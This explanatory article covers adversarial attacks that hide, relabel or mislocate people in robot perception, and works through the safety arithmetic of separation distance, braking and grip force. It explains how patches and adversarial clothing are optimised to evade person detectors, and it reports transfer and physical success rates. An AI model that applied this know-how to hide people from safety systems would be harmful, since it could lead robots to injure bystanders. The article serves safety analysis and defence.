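# Adversarial misclassification of humans in robot perception and the resulting safety failures

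## How robots recognise people and how that recognition can be attacked

Adversarial misclassification of humans is the deliberate manipulation of a robot's vision so that its software misses a person, mistakes them for something else, or locates them in the wrong place. Warehouse vehicles, robot arms, delivery robots, drones and self-driving cars all move near people, and most rely on learned vision models to tell people from objects. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can completely change these models' output while a human viewer still recognises what the picture shows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first effective method for finding such changes in neural networks to 2013. Most research since then has measured the models' errors, but safety depends on how the machine moves afterwards. That movement depends on which parts of the robot's system receive the model's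 output.

### One camera frame, from pixels to motion

*ZONDA* (Liang, Liao and Zhang, 2026) describes an indoor navigation system that searches multi-storey homes for a named object while avoiding people. The description is detailed enough to trace how the system processes a single frame. The team ran the system in simulation and on a two-legged robot but did not test any attacks on it.

The frame comes from a camera that records colour and depth. A vision backbone, the pretrained part of a vision model, turns the image into features, which are long lists of numbers summarising textures and shapes. A detector uses those features to draw boxes around objects, each with a class label and a confidence score. For each pedestrian, the software also outlines the body in the image and uses the depth readings inside the outline to compute the person's centre in three dimensions.

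One position says nothing about movement, so the next stage links positions over time. An assignment algorithm matches each new detection to an existing track, the record of one object across frames, and rejects pairs that lie too far apart. A Kalman filter, which blends each new measurement with a forecast from the earlier ones, keeps an estimate of position $(x, y)$ and velocity $(v_x, v_y)$. The predicted path is then a straight line:

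$$\mathbf{p}(t) = [\,x + v_x t,\; y + v_y t\,]$$

Liang and colleagues predict the person's positions up to three seconds ahead in half-second steps. The motion planner marks the person and the predicted positions as obstacles on a grid map, widens them by 0.50 m, and searches for a route around them. A controller converts the route into movement commands.

The pedestrian stages help the system reach its goal when pedestrians are present. With one simulated pedestrian added to each run, it succeeded in 48.8% of runs, compared with 30.9% for an older system without these stages. Without pedestrians, the two systems performed almost equally, at 66.5% and 65.4%. Some newer robots replace this chain of stages with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements.

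### What a detector outputs

A detector generates far more candidate boxes than it includes in its final output. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes the format of these candidates in YOLOv2, a widely used detector at the time. Each candidate has four numbers for the box's position and size, an object score for whether the box contains anything, and a class score for each class the detector has learned. Some detectors have no separate object score, but all of them produce a final confidence value for each label.

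Two filters follow. One discards candidates whose confidence falls below a threshold, and in many detectors another removes boxes that largely overlap a stronger one. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, express the first filter as a margin, with $s(x)$ for the confidence of the candidate that matches a person in image $x$ and $\tau$ for the threshold:

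$$g(x) = \log s(x) - \log \tau$$

The person stays on the list while $g(x)$ is positive. With a threshold of 0.40, a tiny change to the image that lowers a person's score from 0.41 to 0.39 keeps that person from reaching the tracker. Lowering the threshold would keep more people but also admit more false detections, and a robot that stops for these gets little work done.

Once it passes the filters, the label "person" affects several later decisions. Mapping software uses it to decide what to leave out. The pipeline in *MobileOcc* (2025), for example, masks laser points on pedestrians to keep them out of the static map. Prediction software uses the label to decide which objects' paths to predict. One prediction module in Autoware, an open-source driving system, has a setting that lists the classes whose predicted paths it publishes. If the list contains only vehicles and pedestrians, the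 module publishes no path for an object of unknown class. Autoware's *map based prediction* has a separate minimum-speed setting for people using a crosswalk.

### Adversarial examples and patches

An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model errs. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, give the standard form. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the clean image $x$ and looks for the one that best serves the attack:

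$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta} L_{adv}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \Theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x) < \epsilon$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $\Theta$ is the model's parameters, and $L_{adv}$ is a quantity that falls as the model's output gets closer to the error the attacker wants. The distance $d$ measures how much the altered image differs from the original, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. If $\epsilon$ is small, a human viewer may not notice the change.

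That definition suits an attacker who can edit the image file. Someone standing in front of a robot usually cannot, and can only change part of the scene. An adversarial patch fits this situation: it is a localised pattern, printed or displayed, that may look as conspicuous as the attacker likes but covers only a small area. If $M$ is a mask with ones where the patch lies and zeros elsewhere, and $p$ is the pattern, then

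$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot p$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The limit now falls on the area of $M$, with no cap on how much each pixel inside it changes. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used a mask of this kind to confine their changes to stickers on a real stop sign. Filmed from a moving car, the stickers produced the intended wrong label in 84.8% of the frames. The target was a sign classifier that the team had built themselves, it controlled no vehicle, and no person was involved. Two years later Thys and colleagues made what they believed was the first such attack on a class as varied as people, using a square of cardboard about 40 cm across that a person holds in front of the body. A patch must also survive printing, distance and changing angles, which attackers handle by optimising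 over many simulated views.

The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the pattern. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only its outputs. NIST calls the white-box assumption very strong but defends its use in testing because it shows how a system performs against a worst-case adversary. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, further divides both groups into digital attacks, which alter image data, and physical attacks, which alter the scene. A success rate means little unless the reader knows which kind of attack produced it, because a physical white-box test and a digital black-box test measure different things.

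To attack a black-box model, attackers usually rely on transfer. They optimise the attack against a model they own, to which they have white-box access, and hope it also works on the robot's. Success rates vary widely. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026), a patch optimised on one detector succeeded in 88.9% of trials on that detector, 90.6% on a second and 59.3% on a third. Those tests used aerial images of vehicles, not people. *SwitchPatch* (2025) reports a steeper drop between detectors with different designs. In one scenario, a pattern made for one YOLO version succeeded 50.0% of the time on another version and 26.1% on EfficientDet, which is from a different detector family.

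### Hidden, relabelled or mislocated

A detector can make three kinds of error about a person that matter for a robot. A hiding attack makes the detector miss the person. A relabelling attack makes it classify the person as something else, such as a sign or a box. A mislocation attack makes it report an object in the wrong place. *ODPure* (2026) makes the same distinction between hiding and relabelling for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants the weakness during training. It describes relabelling as changing the label on an accurate bounding box, and hiding as removing both the box and the label.

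Which error an attacker causes depends on which score the attack lowers. When Thys and colleagues lowered the class score for "person", the detector tended to switch to another class, and one of their patches came to resemble a teddy bear. Lowering the object score was more effective and made the detector miss the person entirely. With the object-score patch digitally pasted onto photographs of pedestrians, the detector found 26.5% of the people it had found before, compared with 77.6% for the class-score patch and 87.1% for a patch of random noise.

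Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, found a wider gap between hiding and relabelling objects on a newer detector, YOLOv11. One black-box method, allowed to alter half a percent of the image, removed 76.9% of detections but changed the class in only 5.6% of cases. They tested only the model, using everyday photographs of many object classes. Hiding an object is probably easier because it only requires lowering one score below the threshold, whereas relabelling also requires raising another class's score above it.

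Published success rates often don't separate these errors. Xu and colleagues count a pedestrian as vanished when no remaining "person" box overlaps the true position well enough. A pedestrian relabelled as a sign therefore counts as vanished, as does one whose box has shifted too far away. Their attacks were white-box and digital, on road images with no vehicle in the loop, so the experiment didn't need to distinguish between these errors, although a robot's planner would.

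*Bi3* (2026), a dataset of robots and people moving around each other, helps illustrate the difference between hiding a person from a robot and relabelling them. Its robots ran with several models of human motion. Under one, the robot did not perceive people at all. Under another it treated them as static obstacles, and under a third it assumed they moved at a constant velocity. These closely match how a robot treats a hidden person, a relabelled person and a correctly recognised person. The robot does not predict a relabelled person's path or keep any extra margin reserved for humans, but the person still occupies space on the map, and the planner routes around that space. A planner that works only from the list of detections treats the space where a hidden person stands as free.

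Making a robot misjudge where a person is can be nearly as bad as hiding the person from it. A system like that of Liang and colleagues estimates distance from the depth readings inside the person's outline, so if the outline shifted onto the wall behind them, the system would place the person at the wall.

Many robots also build a map from raw geometry, and a person hidden from the recognition system may still appear there as an unlabelled shape. Spot, the four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, works this way. The company's page *How Spot Avoids Obstacles* says that the base robot uses five depth cameras and tries to keep about 7.5 cm from obstacles. It also warns that Spot may fail to detect moving obstacles and may collide with people. McDonald and Yu's *Put It in Context with Visual Foundation Models* describes adding learned labels to this geometry so that Spot treats carts, wires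 and ladders differently from other shapes. If such a robot loses a label, it first loses the extra caution tied to that label, and may still detect the object as an obstacle.

The other exception concerns the new label, since a person relabelled as something the robot may push could be worse off than one relabelled as a pillar. In *Adaptive Cost-Map-based Path Planning in Partially Unknown Environments with Movable Obstacles* (2025), a wheeled robot compares laser scans with its stored map and tags anything missing from the map as movable. It gives these objects a reduced crossing cost, which rises only once the robot slows or stalls against them. No attacker is involved in that work.

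### The iCub study of 2017

*Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) was an early demonstration that robots inherit this weakness. It studied the vision system of iCub, a child-sized humanoid research robot. Retraining a deep network on the robot took too much computing power, so iCub used a pretrained network to turn each image into 4,096 features and a small classifier to name the object from those features. Only the classifier learned from new experience.

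The team attacked this system by altering images of 28 household objects that iCub had recorded. Some attacks aimed to cause any misclassification, while others aimed for a specific wrong answer. In one of the latter, the classifier identified a bottle of detergent as a cup. The team also restricted the changes to the detergent's label, to simulate a sticker. They built no physical object, the robot did not move, and none of the images showed a person.

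Melis and colleagues altered images by the same total amount in two ways, at random and in the adversarial direction, and measured how far the features moved. Random changes moved them by 0.022 on average and adversarial changes by 2.386, roughly a hundred times as far. The attack therefore works because the backbone, which extracts the features, is unstable under adversarial changes. The researchers also tried a classifier that rejected images whose features were unlike any in training, and attackers then needed larger changes. With enough change, though, the features landed among those of genuine examples of the wrong object, where no adjustment to the classifier could separate them. Any robot that runs its own small classifier on a pretrained backbone may have the same weakness.

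### From a wrong frame to an injury

None of these experiments shows a robot hurting anyone, and a single wrong frame would rarely be enough to cause an injury. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), a camera tracked people 30 times a second while the robot moved at an average of 0.7 m/s, so the robot covered a little over 2 cm between frames. Robots also have to cope with bad frames when nobody is attacking them. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) reports jitter, noise and occasional gaps in live estimates of a person's position, and its system filters the estimates before predicting anything. A tracker can usually bridge a short gap by assuming the person is still moving at their last known velocity.

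How long an attack keeps a person hidden matters more than its success rate per frame. Suppose an attack hides a person from the detector in 85% of frames. If each frame failed independently, the chance of thirty misses in a row, or one second at 30 frames per second, would be $0.85^{30}$, which is under 1%. Real failures are not independent, because consecutive frames show nearly the same view, and an attack that works from one angle may keep working for as long as the robot holds that angle. The same average success rate can therefore cover either a full second of missed detections or scattered misses that the tracker can bridge.

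Anderson and Shumailov argue in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* that a fragile model should be judged as one component of a larger system, which may detect the attack and slow down or stop. Whether a given robot does so has to be tested. For an attack to injure someone, the error has to last longer than the robot's existing track of the person, the planner has to choose a motion that reaches them, every other sensor and safety function has to let that motion continue, and the contact has to be hard enough to do harm. A detector's success rate is evidence about at most the first of these conditions.

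## What changes in a robot's motion when a person is labelled as an object

One can calculate with simple arithmetic how much a wrong label can change a robot's motion, without running an attack. The formulas come from industrial robot safety, where engineers have long had to decide how close a moving machine may come to a person. The studies behind these formulas did not involve attackers.

### Keeping a distance or keeping contact gentle

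Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops a robot before a person can reach it. In the robot cells of *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner watches a protective field around the arm and a wider warning field. The arm runs at normal speed while the warning field is clear and stops once someone enters the protective field. In between, a factor $s$ scales its speed with the person's distance $d$:

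$$s(d) = \frac{d - d_0}{d_1 - d_0}$$

Here $d_0$ is the boundary of the protective field and $d_1$ is the boundary of the warning field. When a person is halfway between them, the arm slows to half speed.

Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it below injury limits, which vary by body part. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) uses energy limits of 1.6 J for the chest, 0.49 J for the hand and 0.11 J for the face for contact with a blunt surface. Kinetic energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so for the test arm, which had an effective mass of 4.26 kg at the point of contact, these limits correspond to about 0.87, 0.48 and 0.23 m/s. If the arm traps a hand against a sharp edge, the limit falls to 0.02 J, or about 0.10 m/s.

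Neither function requires identifying objects. In *Speed and Separation Monitoring using on-robot Time-of-Flight laser-ranging sensor arrays*, Kumar, Arora and Sahin (2019) mounted three rings of range sensors on a robot arm and set its speed from the nearest reading. Their software ignored only readings from the arm itself and from known fixtures, so relabelling a person as a box would not have changed the arm's speed.

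Designers add recognition because a robot that is equally cautious around everything works slowly. Thumm and colleagues replayed recorded human movements to a simulated arm under several safety methods. An arm that stopped whenever any body part came within 1.17 m of its base covered 6.8% of the path it would have covered without a safety function. An arm with its speed capped at 0.25 m/s covered 38.5%. The team's own method, which tracks each body part and checks whether the arm could trap it, reached 92.6%. Its safety proof assumes that the system measures the person's pose with a bounded error. A motion-tracking system met that condition in the laboratory, but an attack that hid the person from a camera would violate it.

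### The separation distance with the person's speed set to zero

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with people, defines the protective separation distance. With constant speeds, the formula is

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The person approaches at speed $v_h$ and the robot moves towards them at $v_r$. The system takes time $T_r$ to react, and the robot then takes time $T_s$ to stop. The person therefore walks a distance $v_h(T_r + T_s)$ before the robot is still, while the robot covers $v_r T_r$ before it starts to brake and $S_s$ while braking. $C$ allows for how far a hand or arm can intrude into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ covers error in the person's measured position, and $Z_r$ covers error in the robot's. These last three terms are often small. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable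 Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), for example, uses 0.08 m for $C$ and 0.02 m for each of the others.

The usual value of $v_h$ is 1.6 m/s, a walking speed taken from ISO 13855. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes how ISO incorporated the specification into ISO 10218-2 in 2025 and put the distance calculation in a binding annex. ISO 10218-2 covers industrial robots, so the formula is not binding for a delivery robot, though it is still a guide to the physics.

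For example, suppose an arm moving at 1 m/s reacts in 0.1 s, then brakes to a stop in another 0.4 s over 0.2 m, and the last three terms add up to 0.2 m. If the software treats the person as a static object, it assumes they will stay where they are, so $v_h$ becomes zero.

| Part of the distance | Person | Static object |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person's movement, $v_h(T_r + T_s)$ | 0.8 m | 0 m |
| Robot's movement before braking, $v_r T_r$ | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
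| Braking distance, $S_s$ | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Intrusion and position errors, $C + Z_d + Z_r$ | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| **Separation distance, $S$** | **1.3 m** | **0.5 m** |

These round numbers are close to those of a real installation. In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) calculated 1.17 m for an industrial arm with the same top speed and reaction time. The person's movement accounted for 0.85 m of that, almost three quarters.

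In *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) proposed multiplying the human-movement term by 1 for a person and 0 for anything else, so that robot arms would not slow down for passing transport vehicles. For an arm moving at 2.5 m/s, they report that this reduces the required separation from 3.5 m to 1.5 m.

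Suppose a person walks towards the arm in the worked example at 1.6 m/s while the software applies the 0.5 m distance. The gap shrinks from 0.5 m to 0.24 m during the arm's reaction time, before it starts to brake. Contact follows about 0.1 s later, with the arm still moving at 0.76 m/s. With the effective mass of Thumm and colleagues' arm, it would carry 1.2 J of kinetic energy, two and a half times their limit for a hand. An independent speed cap under power and force limiting would still reduce the impact.

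Rearranging the same relation gives a speed limit for any given distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use this form as their baseline:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a_s T_r)^2 + 2a_s(d - d_{\min})} - a_s T_r - v_h$$

Here $a_s$ is the braking rate, $d$ is the current distance and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance allowed. The settings were 2.5 m/s² for braking, 0.15 s for reaction time and 0.25 m for the smallest distance. With a person 1 m away, the speed limit is 0.56 m/s, but labelling the person as a static object sets $v_h$ to zero and raises the limit to 1.60 m/s. At 0.5 m, the wrong label raises the limit from 0.01 m/s to 0.80 m/s, so the robot can keep moving when it should have almost stopped.

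Some systems would not keep even the shorter distance. Parma and colleagues and Svarny and colleagues both used a camera to find points on the human body, such as wrists and shoulders, and measured the robot's distance to those points. Svarny and colleagues discarded any point with a confidence below 0.6. If an attack pushed every point below that threshold, the software would have no distance to check. In such a system, the separation limit disappears whether the attack hides the person or relabels them as a box. As a backup, Svarny and colleagues left on the arm's built-in collision detection, and Parma and colleagues added a radar-camera sensor to check the person's position.

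A mislocation attack affects the formula differently. If the system places a person 0.6 m further away than they are, a reported separation of 1.3 m is really 0.7 m. The term $Z_d$ allows for position errors, but engineers size it for ordinary ones. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, which uses learned models to locate people, notes that the uncertainty terms must account for worst-case software timing and hardware faults. A deliberately shifted detection is neither, so a developer could follow that guidance and still make $Z_d$ too small.

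### Replanning around someone who is walking

A mobile robot can also avoid a person by changing its route. Suppose a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s is 4.5 m from the point where its path crosses a person's. The person is walking at 1.4 m/s and is 4.2 m from the same point. Both will reach it in 3 s.

A planner that predicts three seconds ahead, like the one by Liang and colleagues, detects this conflict immediately and has plenty of room to avoid it. If the robot slowed to about 1.1 m/s, it would reach the crossing point a second after the person, who would by then be 1.4 m past it.

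With a static label, the software still updates the person's position in every frame, but every new plan treats the latest position as permanent. If the planner keeps 0.5 m clear on each side of the robot's path, it finds no conflict until the person steps into that band. At 1.4 m/s, this happens about 0.36 s before they reach the crossing point. The robot is then 0.54 m away. Braking from speed $v$ at rate $a$ takes a distance of

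$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 2} \approx 0.56\ \text{m}$$

at 2 m/s², which is already more than the room left. A reaction time of 0.1 s adds another 0.15 m, and the robot would reach the crossing point at 0.84 m/s. Even that is generous, because the calculation treats both as points, and a real robot and a real person would touch sooner.

The robot's speed matters here as much as the label. At 1 m/s, a robot due at the crossing point at the same moment would barely stop in time, since it would need 0.35 m to react and stop and would have 0.36 m.

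Swerving may not help either. A planner that treats a walking person as a static obstacle doesn't predict their motion, so it may steer the robot in front of them instead of behind. If the robot passes half a metre in front of them, they can close that gap in 0.36 s.

How well a robot predicts the path of a mislabelled person depends on how its software uses the label. Some software predicts a path for anything that moves, including a person labelled as a box and walking at 1.4 m/s. Other software predicts paths only for certain classes, as one of Autoware's settings does, so a mislabelled person may not get one. A label that keeps changing can also disrupt prediction if the software starts a new track with each change, because it needs several frames to estimate a velocity. In 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian before hitting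 and killing her, with no attacker involved.

*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that also replans, using two layers of software. One compares the arm's upcoming positions with the tracked human body and plans a new path if they come too close. The other uses the separation formula to scale the arm's speed, and requests a new path when the speed drops too far. Both layers rely on the same human tracking, so losing track of the person could disable both replanning and slowing.

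Standards for fixed machinery are only starting to cover mobile robots. ISO 13855 calculates how far a light curtain must stand from a hazard by multiplying the person's approach speed by the stopping time and adding an allowance for reach. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a walking robot may also approach the curtain, so the closing speed is the sum of the two speeds. The robot's stopping time also varies with its balance and stage of stride. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery positioning of safeguards* (2024), the new edition of ISO 13855 adds a dynamic separation distance for mobile applications where the direction of a person's approach is unknown.

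### Grasping

A wrong label can make a robot reach for the wrong target, pass too close to a person on the way to the right one, or grip with a force suited to an object.

To make a person's hand the robot's target, an attacker must get the detector to label it as something the robot is meant to pick up. Hiding the hand from the detector is not enough. On the detector they tested, Navaratnarajah and colleagues found relabelling much harder than hiding.

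Making the arm pass too close to a person is easier, because an attacker can hide the person or relabel them as almost anything. The robot can choose the right object and still hit someone's forearm on the way, since a planner for grasping has to allow very small distances to objects. The attack may not need to affect the whole body. In the best-performing setup that Svarny and colleagues tested, the arm slowed from 1 m/s to 0.42 m/s near any tracked body point and stopped only when the head came within 0.60 m. If the system lost only the points on the head, the arm could keep moving at 0.42 m/s beside a face, although ISO/TS 15066, as the team reads it, prohibits any contact between a moving robot and the head.

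Grip force depends on what the robot believes it is holding. For a simple two-fingered grip, friction has to carry the weight, so each finger must press with at least

$$F = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where $m$ is the object's mass, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.4, a 2 kg box needs about 25 N from each finger and a 10 kg metal part about 123 N. If the software looks up the mass from the label, the label also sets how hard the gripper squeezes. Whether the squeeze injures someone depends on the shape of the fingers as well, since a narrow edge concentrates the same force on a smaller area of skin.

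A hand inside a closing gripper cannot move away, so the limits for trapped contact apply from the start. Thumm and colleagues' arm used a force sensor to react within 100 ms of a collision, but contact detection is less useful in a gripper, which is supposed to meet resistance when it closes on an object. Contact limits for people may not apply at all. In *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025), the contact speed limit depends on the maximum force and stiffness for a specific body region, which a box does not have. Himmelsbach and colleagues suggest raising contact limits for non-human objects, which would also raise them for a person labelled as an object.

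An experiment in which a robot arm reaches for someone's hand shows that the robot selected the wrong target. Determining whether its grip would injure the person requires separate measurements of the grip force and the shape of the gripper's fingers.

### When the static label does no harm

A static label gives the right result if the person stays still. In the worked example, 0.5 m is enough for the arm to stop before reaching them. But someone working at a bench beside the robot can stay in one place and still put a hand in its way. ISO 13855 assumes that a reaching hand moves at 2.0 m/s, so it would cover 1 m in the half second the arm needs to stop.

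The label also matters little if the robot keeps wide margins from everything. A scanner with a 1.3 m protective field stops the arm for a person, a cart or a person labelled as a cart. In the replanning example, widening the clearance band from 0.5 m to about 1.13 m would let the robot react and stop half a metre before the crossing point. But the robot would then need more than 2 m of free width, which many aisles don't have. Caution also reduces an arm's output. In a 15,000-second simulation by Parma and colleagues, the standard speed limit held the arm to 15% of its planned speed on average, and it completed 41 laps of its task, compared with 994 for a controller that could swerve around the person.

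In the worked example, the opposite mistake, labelling a box as a person, makes the robot keep 0.8 m more distance than it needs to and perhaps stop unnecessarily. Himmelsbach and colleagues report that their thermal camera could mistake a vehicle with a warm motor for a person, which they considered a loss of efficiency and not a safety problem. The dangerous error could also occur, even without an attack, because in their measurements the wide-angle sensor could not reliably distinguish a person from an empty room beyond 2 m. The software could therefore set the human-movement term to zero for someone still well inside the 3.5 m distance.

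They also proposed a softer version, in which the multiplier is the probability that the object is human. At 50%, the distance in the worked example is 0.9 m, which is too short if the object is a person and longer than necessary if it isn't. This version would also let an attacker shrink the distance gradually by lowering the model's confidence, without changing the label. Keeping the full 1.3 m until the system has strong evidence that the object is not a person would avoid this, but would sacrifice some of the speed that made recognition attractive.

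## Experiments that hide or relabel people in camera, thermal and lidar data

The calculations above assume a wrong label. Whether an attacker can produce one for a real, moving person is a separate question, and most of the evidence comes from experiments on single perception models. Researchers have attacked colour cameras, thermal cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In the tests below, no robot acted on the model's output, so they show how reliably a person can disappear from the data but not what a robot would do next.

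### How a pattern is optimised to hide its wearer

A pattern tuned to one photograph rarely works on the next. The wearer turns, the fabric folds, the light changes, and each of these alters the pixels the detector receives. Expectation over transformation deals with this by optimising the average result over many simulated views. A program pastes the pattern onto people in a large set of photographs, each time with a random size, rotation, brightness and amount of noise. It reads the detector's score for the person in each picture and adjusts the pattern so that the average score falls. Two further terms help the pattern survive printing:

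$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\big[\,s(A(x,p,t))\,\big] + \alpha\,L_{\text{smooth}}(p) + \beta\,L_{\text{print}}(p)$$

Here $p$ is the pattern, $x$ is a training photograph and $t$ is a random transformation. $A$ pastes the transformed pattern onto the person, $s$ is the detector's score for that person, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the other two terms count. The smoothness term adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels:

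$$L_{\text{smooth}}(p) = \sum_{k}\sqrt{h_k^2+v_k^2}$$

For each pixel $k$, $h_k$ is the difference between it and its neighbour to the side, and $v_k$ is the difference between it and the pixel below. A low total means the pattern has little fine speckle, which printers and cameras reproduce badly. The printability term penalises colours that a printer cannot match.

Thys and colleagues used an objective of this kind for their cardboard patch in 2019. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) built on the same method by grouping the pixels into small single-colour areas. From a distance, a camera blends neighbouring colours, and larger areas survive that better than single pixels. They left out the printability term because they showed their patches on a screen.

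An average over frames can be low even if the person is clearly visible in some of them, and a few clear frames may be enough for a robot's tracker to start a track. Two recent methods therefore optimise over whole sequences of movement. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most weight to the frames in which the detector is most confident. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) penalises a detection more heavily the longer the run of misses it interrupts.

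### Printed patches and clothing

The next step after Thys and colleagues' flat, rigid cardboard patch was an adversarial T-shirt, published in 2020. Its designers simulated how fabric deforms so that the pattern would still work when wrinkled, as Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. Later designs cover whole outfits. When Huang and colleagues compared designs on YOLOv2, the 2019 patch succeeded in 52.57% of images, the T-shirt pattern in 50.48% and their own in 89.71%. A plain white pattern also "succeeded" in 16.95%, so ordinary detector error accounts for part of any such figure.

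The four recent camera studies tested their patterns physically under quite different conditions:

| Study | Tested on | Distance and angle | Physical result | Detectors not used in optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | People in printed clothing | 5–30 m, camera 3 or 5 m high | 74.8% of images on YOLOv5 | 3.8–29.9% on Faster R-CNN for YOLO patterns |
| Zhou and colleagues | People in a printed shirt, trousers and hat | From 3 m, twelve directions | 86.2% of frames on YOLOv3 | 62.8–84.1% on four detectors, in physical tests |
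| Bagley and colleagues | Six life-size cardboard cut-outs | 2–9 m, up to 45° to either side | Lower scores, but erratic | Physical results too weak to report |
| Yan and colleagues | Volunteers with a 24 cm patch | 0.5–1.5 m, up to 30° to either side | Strongest when facing the camera | Strong, but digital only |

All four studies count images, videos or trials instead of wearers, so it is hard to tell how much the results depend on one person's build or way of walking.

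Huang and colleagues designed their clothing for cameras on poles and buildings, and the pattern covers about 85% of the body. In 392 of 525 real images (the 74.8% in the table), YOLOv5 gave the wearer a confidence below the threshold of 0.5. Mean confidence fell from 84.30% to 39.38%. The result varied greatly with posture. The detector found people in ordinary clothes every time, but found a standing wearer in only 8.73% of frames and a walking one in 35.63%. The team attributes the difference to swinging limbs, which cover parts of the pattern and expose parts of the body without it. At the camera's 25 frames per second, a walking person is still detected about nine times each second. The usefulness of these detections to a tracker depends on whether they come evenly or in bursts.

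Zhou and colleagues filmed 48 videos of about three seconds each, indoors and outdoors, with the camera 2.5 to 3 m above the ground. The outfit succeeded in 86.2% of frames on average, but the detector missed the wearer from beginning to end in only 19 videos (39.6%). A version optimised frame by frame, without the weighting over the sequence, still succeeded in 71.3% of frames but hid the wearer for a whole video only twice.

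Both teams filmed from well above head height. Cameras on mobile robots are usually mounted lower, and neither study shows how the clothing would perform at that height.

The tests by Bagley and colleagues are the most controlled of the four, because cut-outs hold still and a screen can show each patch in exactly the same place. The team measured average precision, which combines how many people a detector finds with how many false detections it makes, and set it at 100% for images without a patch. On digital images, their best patch cut YOLOv2's average precision to 16.28%, compared with 24.97% for the 2019 patch and 92.23% for random noise. In front of a real camera, the new patches usually beat the 2019 patch, but the effect tended to weaken with distance and varied in ways the team could not fully explain. When real people wore the patches and turned, moved sideways or stretched, the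 detector still usually found them.

Yan and colleagues tested at short range, within 1.5 m of the camera, with 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. That is close to the 1.3 m separation distance in the worked example for a robot arm. The results apply more to arms than to vehicles, because a mobile robot that first recognises a person at 1.5 m has often done so too late.

Light and weather also affect detection. In rendered street scenes on a sunny day, Huang and colleagues found that detection failed for 5.56% of people without a pattern and 29% to 46% of those wearing one of their patterns. On a clear night, it failed for 30.56% of people without a pattern and 54% to 79% of those wearing one. *MotionPatch* (November 2026) optimises a patch on a pedestrian moving continuously through a reconstructed driving scene, with light and occlusion matched to the scene. Its physical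 tests vary movement, light and occlusion.

### Detectors the pattern was not made for

An attacker seldom knows which detector a robot runs, so the practical risk depends on how well an attack developed on one detector works on others. The evidence is mixed. In physical tests, the outfit that Zhou and colleagues developed on YOLOv3 fooled YOLOv8 in 84.1% of frames and Deformable DETR, which has a different design, in 62.8%. Bagley and colleagues also tried physical tests on other detectors and write that the results "were not good enough to be reported".

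Body coverage probably explains part of this gap. Bagley and colleagues used a single patch, whereas Zhou and colleagues covered the wearer from head to ankle. Removing only the hat cut the outfit's success rate in physical tests on YOLOv3 from 86.2% to 61.7%.

Detector size also seems to matter. With one of Bagley and colleagues' patches pasted onto photographs, average precision fell to 34% on the smallest YOLOv5 model but only to 78% on the largest. Huang and colleagues obtained their 74.8% on that smallest model, and the newer YOLO models they tested were also the smallest versions. Small versions run fast on limited hardware, which makes them attractive for robots, but the 74.8% figure is weak evidence about larger ones.

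Newer detectors can resist adversarial patterns better. A pattern that Huang and colleagues optimised on YOLOv2 reduced the share of people found to 63.81% on YOLOv8 and 67.05% on YOLOv10, but YOLOv12 still found 92.38%. Patterns they optimised on YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN in at most 29.90% of cases, while those optimised on Deformable DETR succeeded against YOLO models in about 74%. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 79.24% for a YOLOv2 pattern on Faster R-CNN, which is inconsistent with the 29.90% maximum, and they do not explain the difference.

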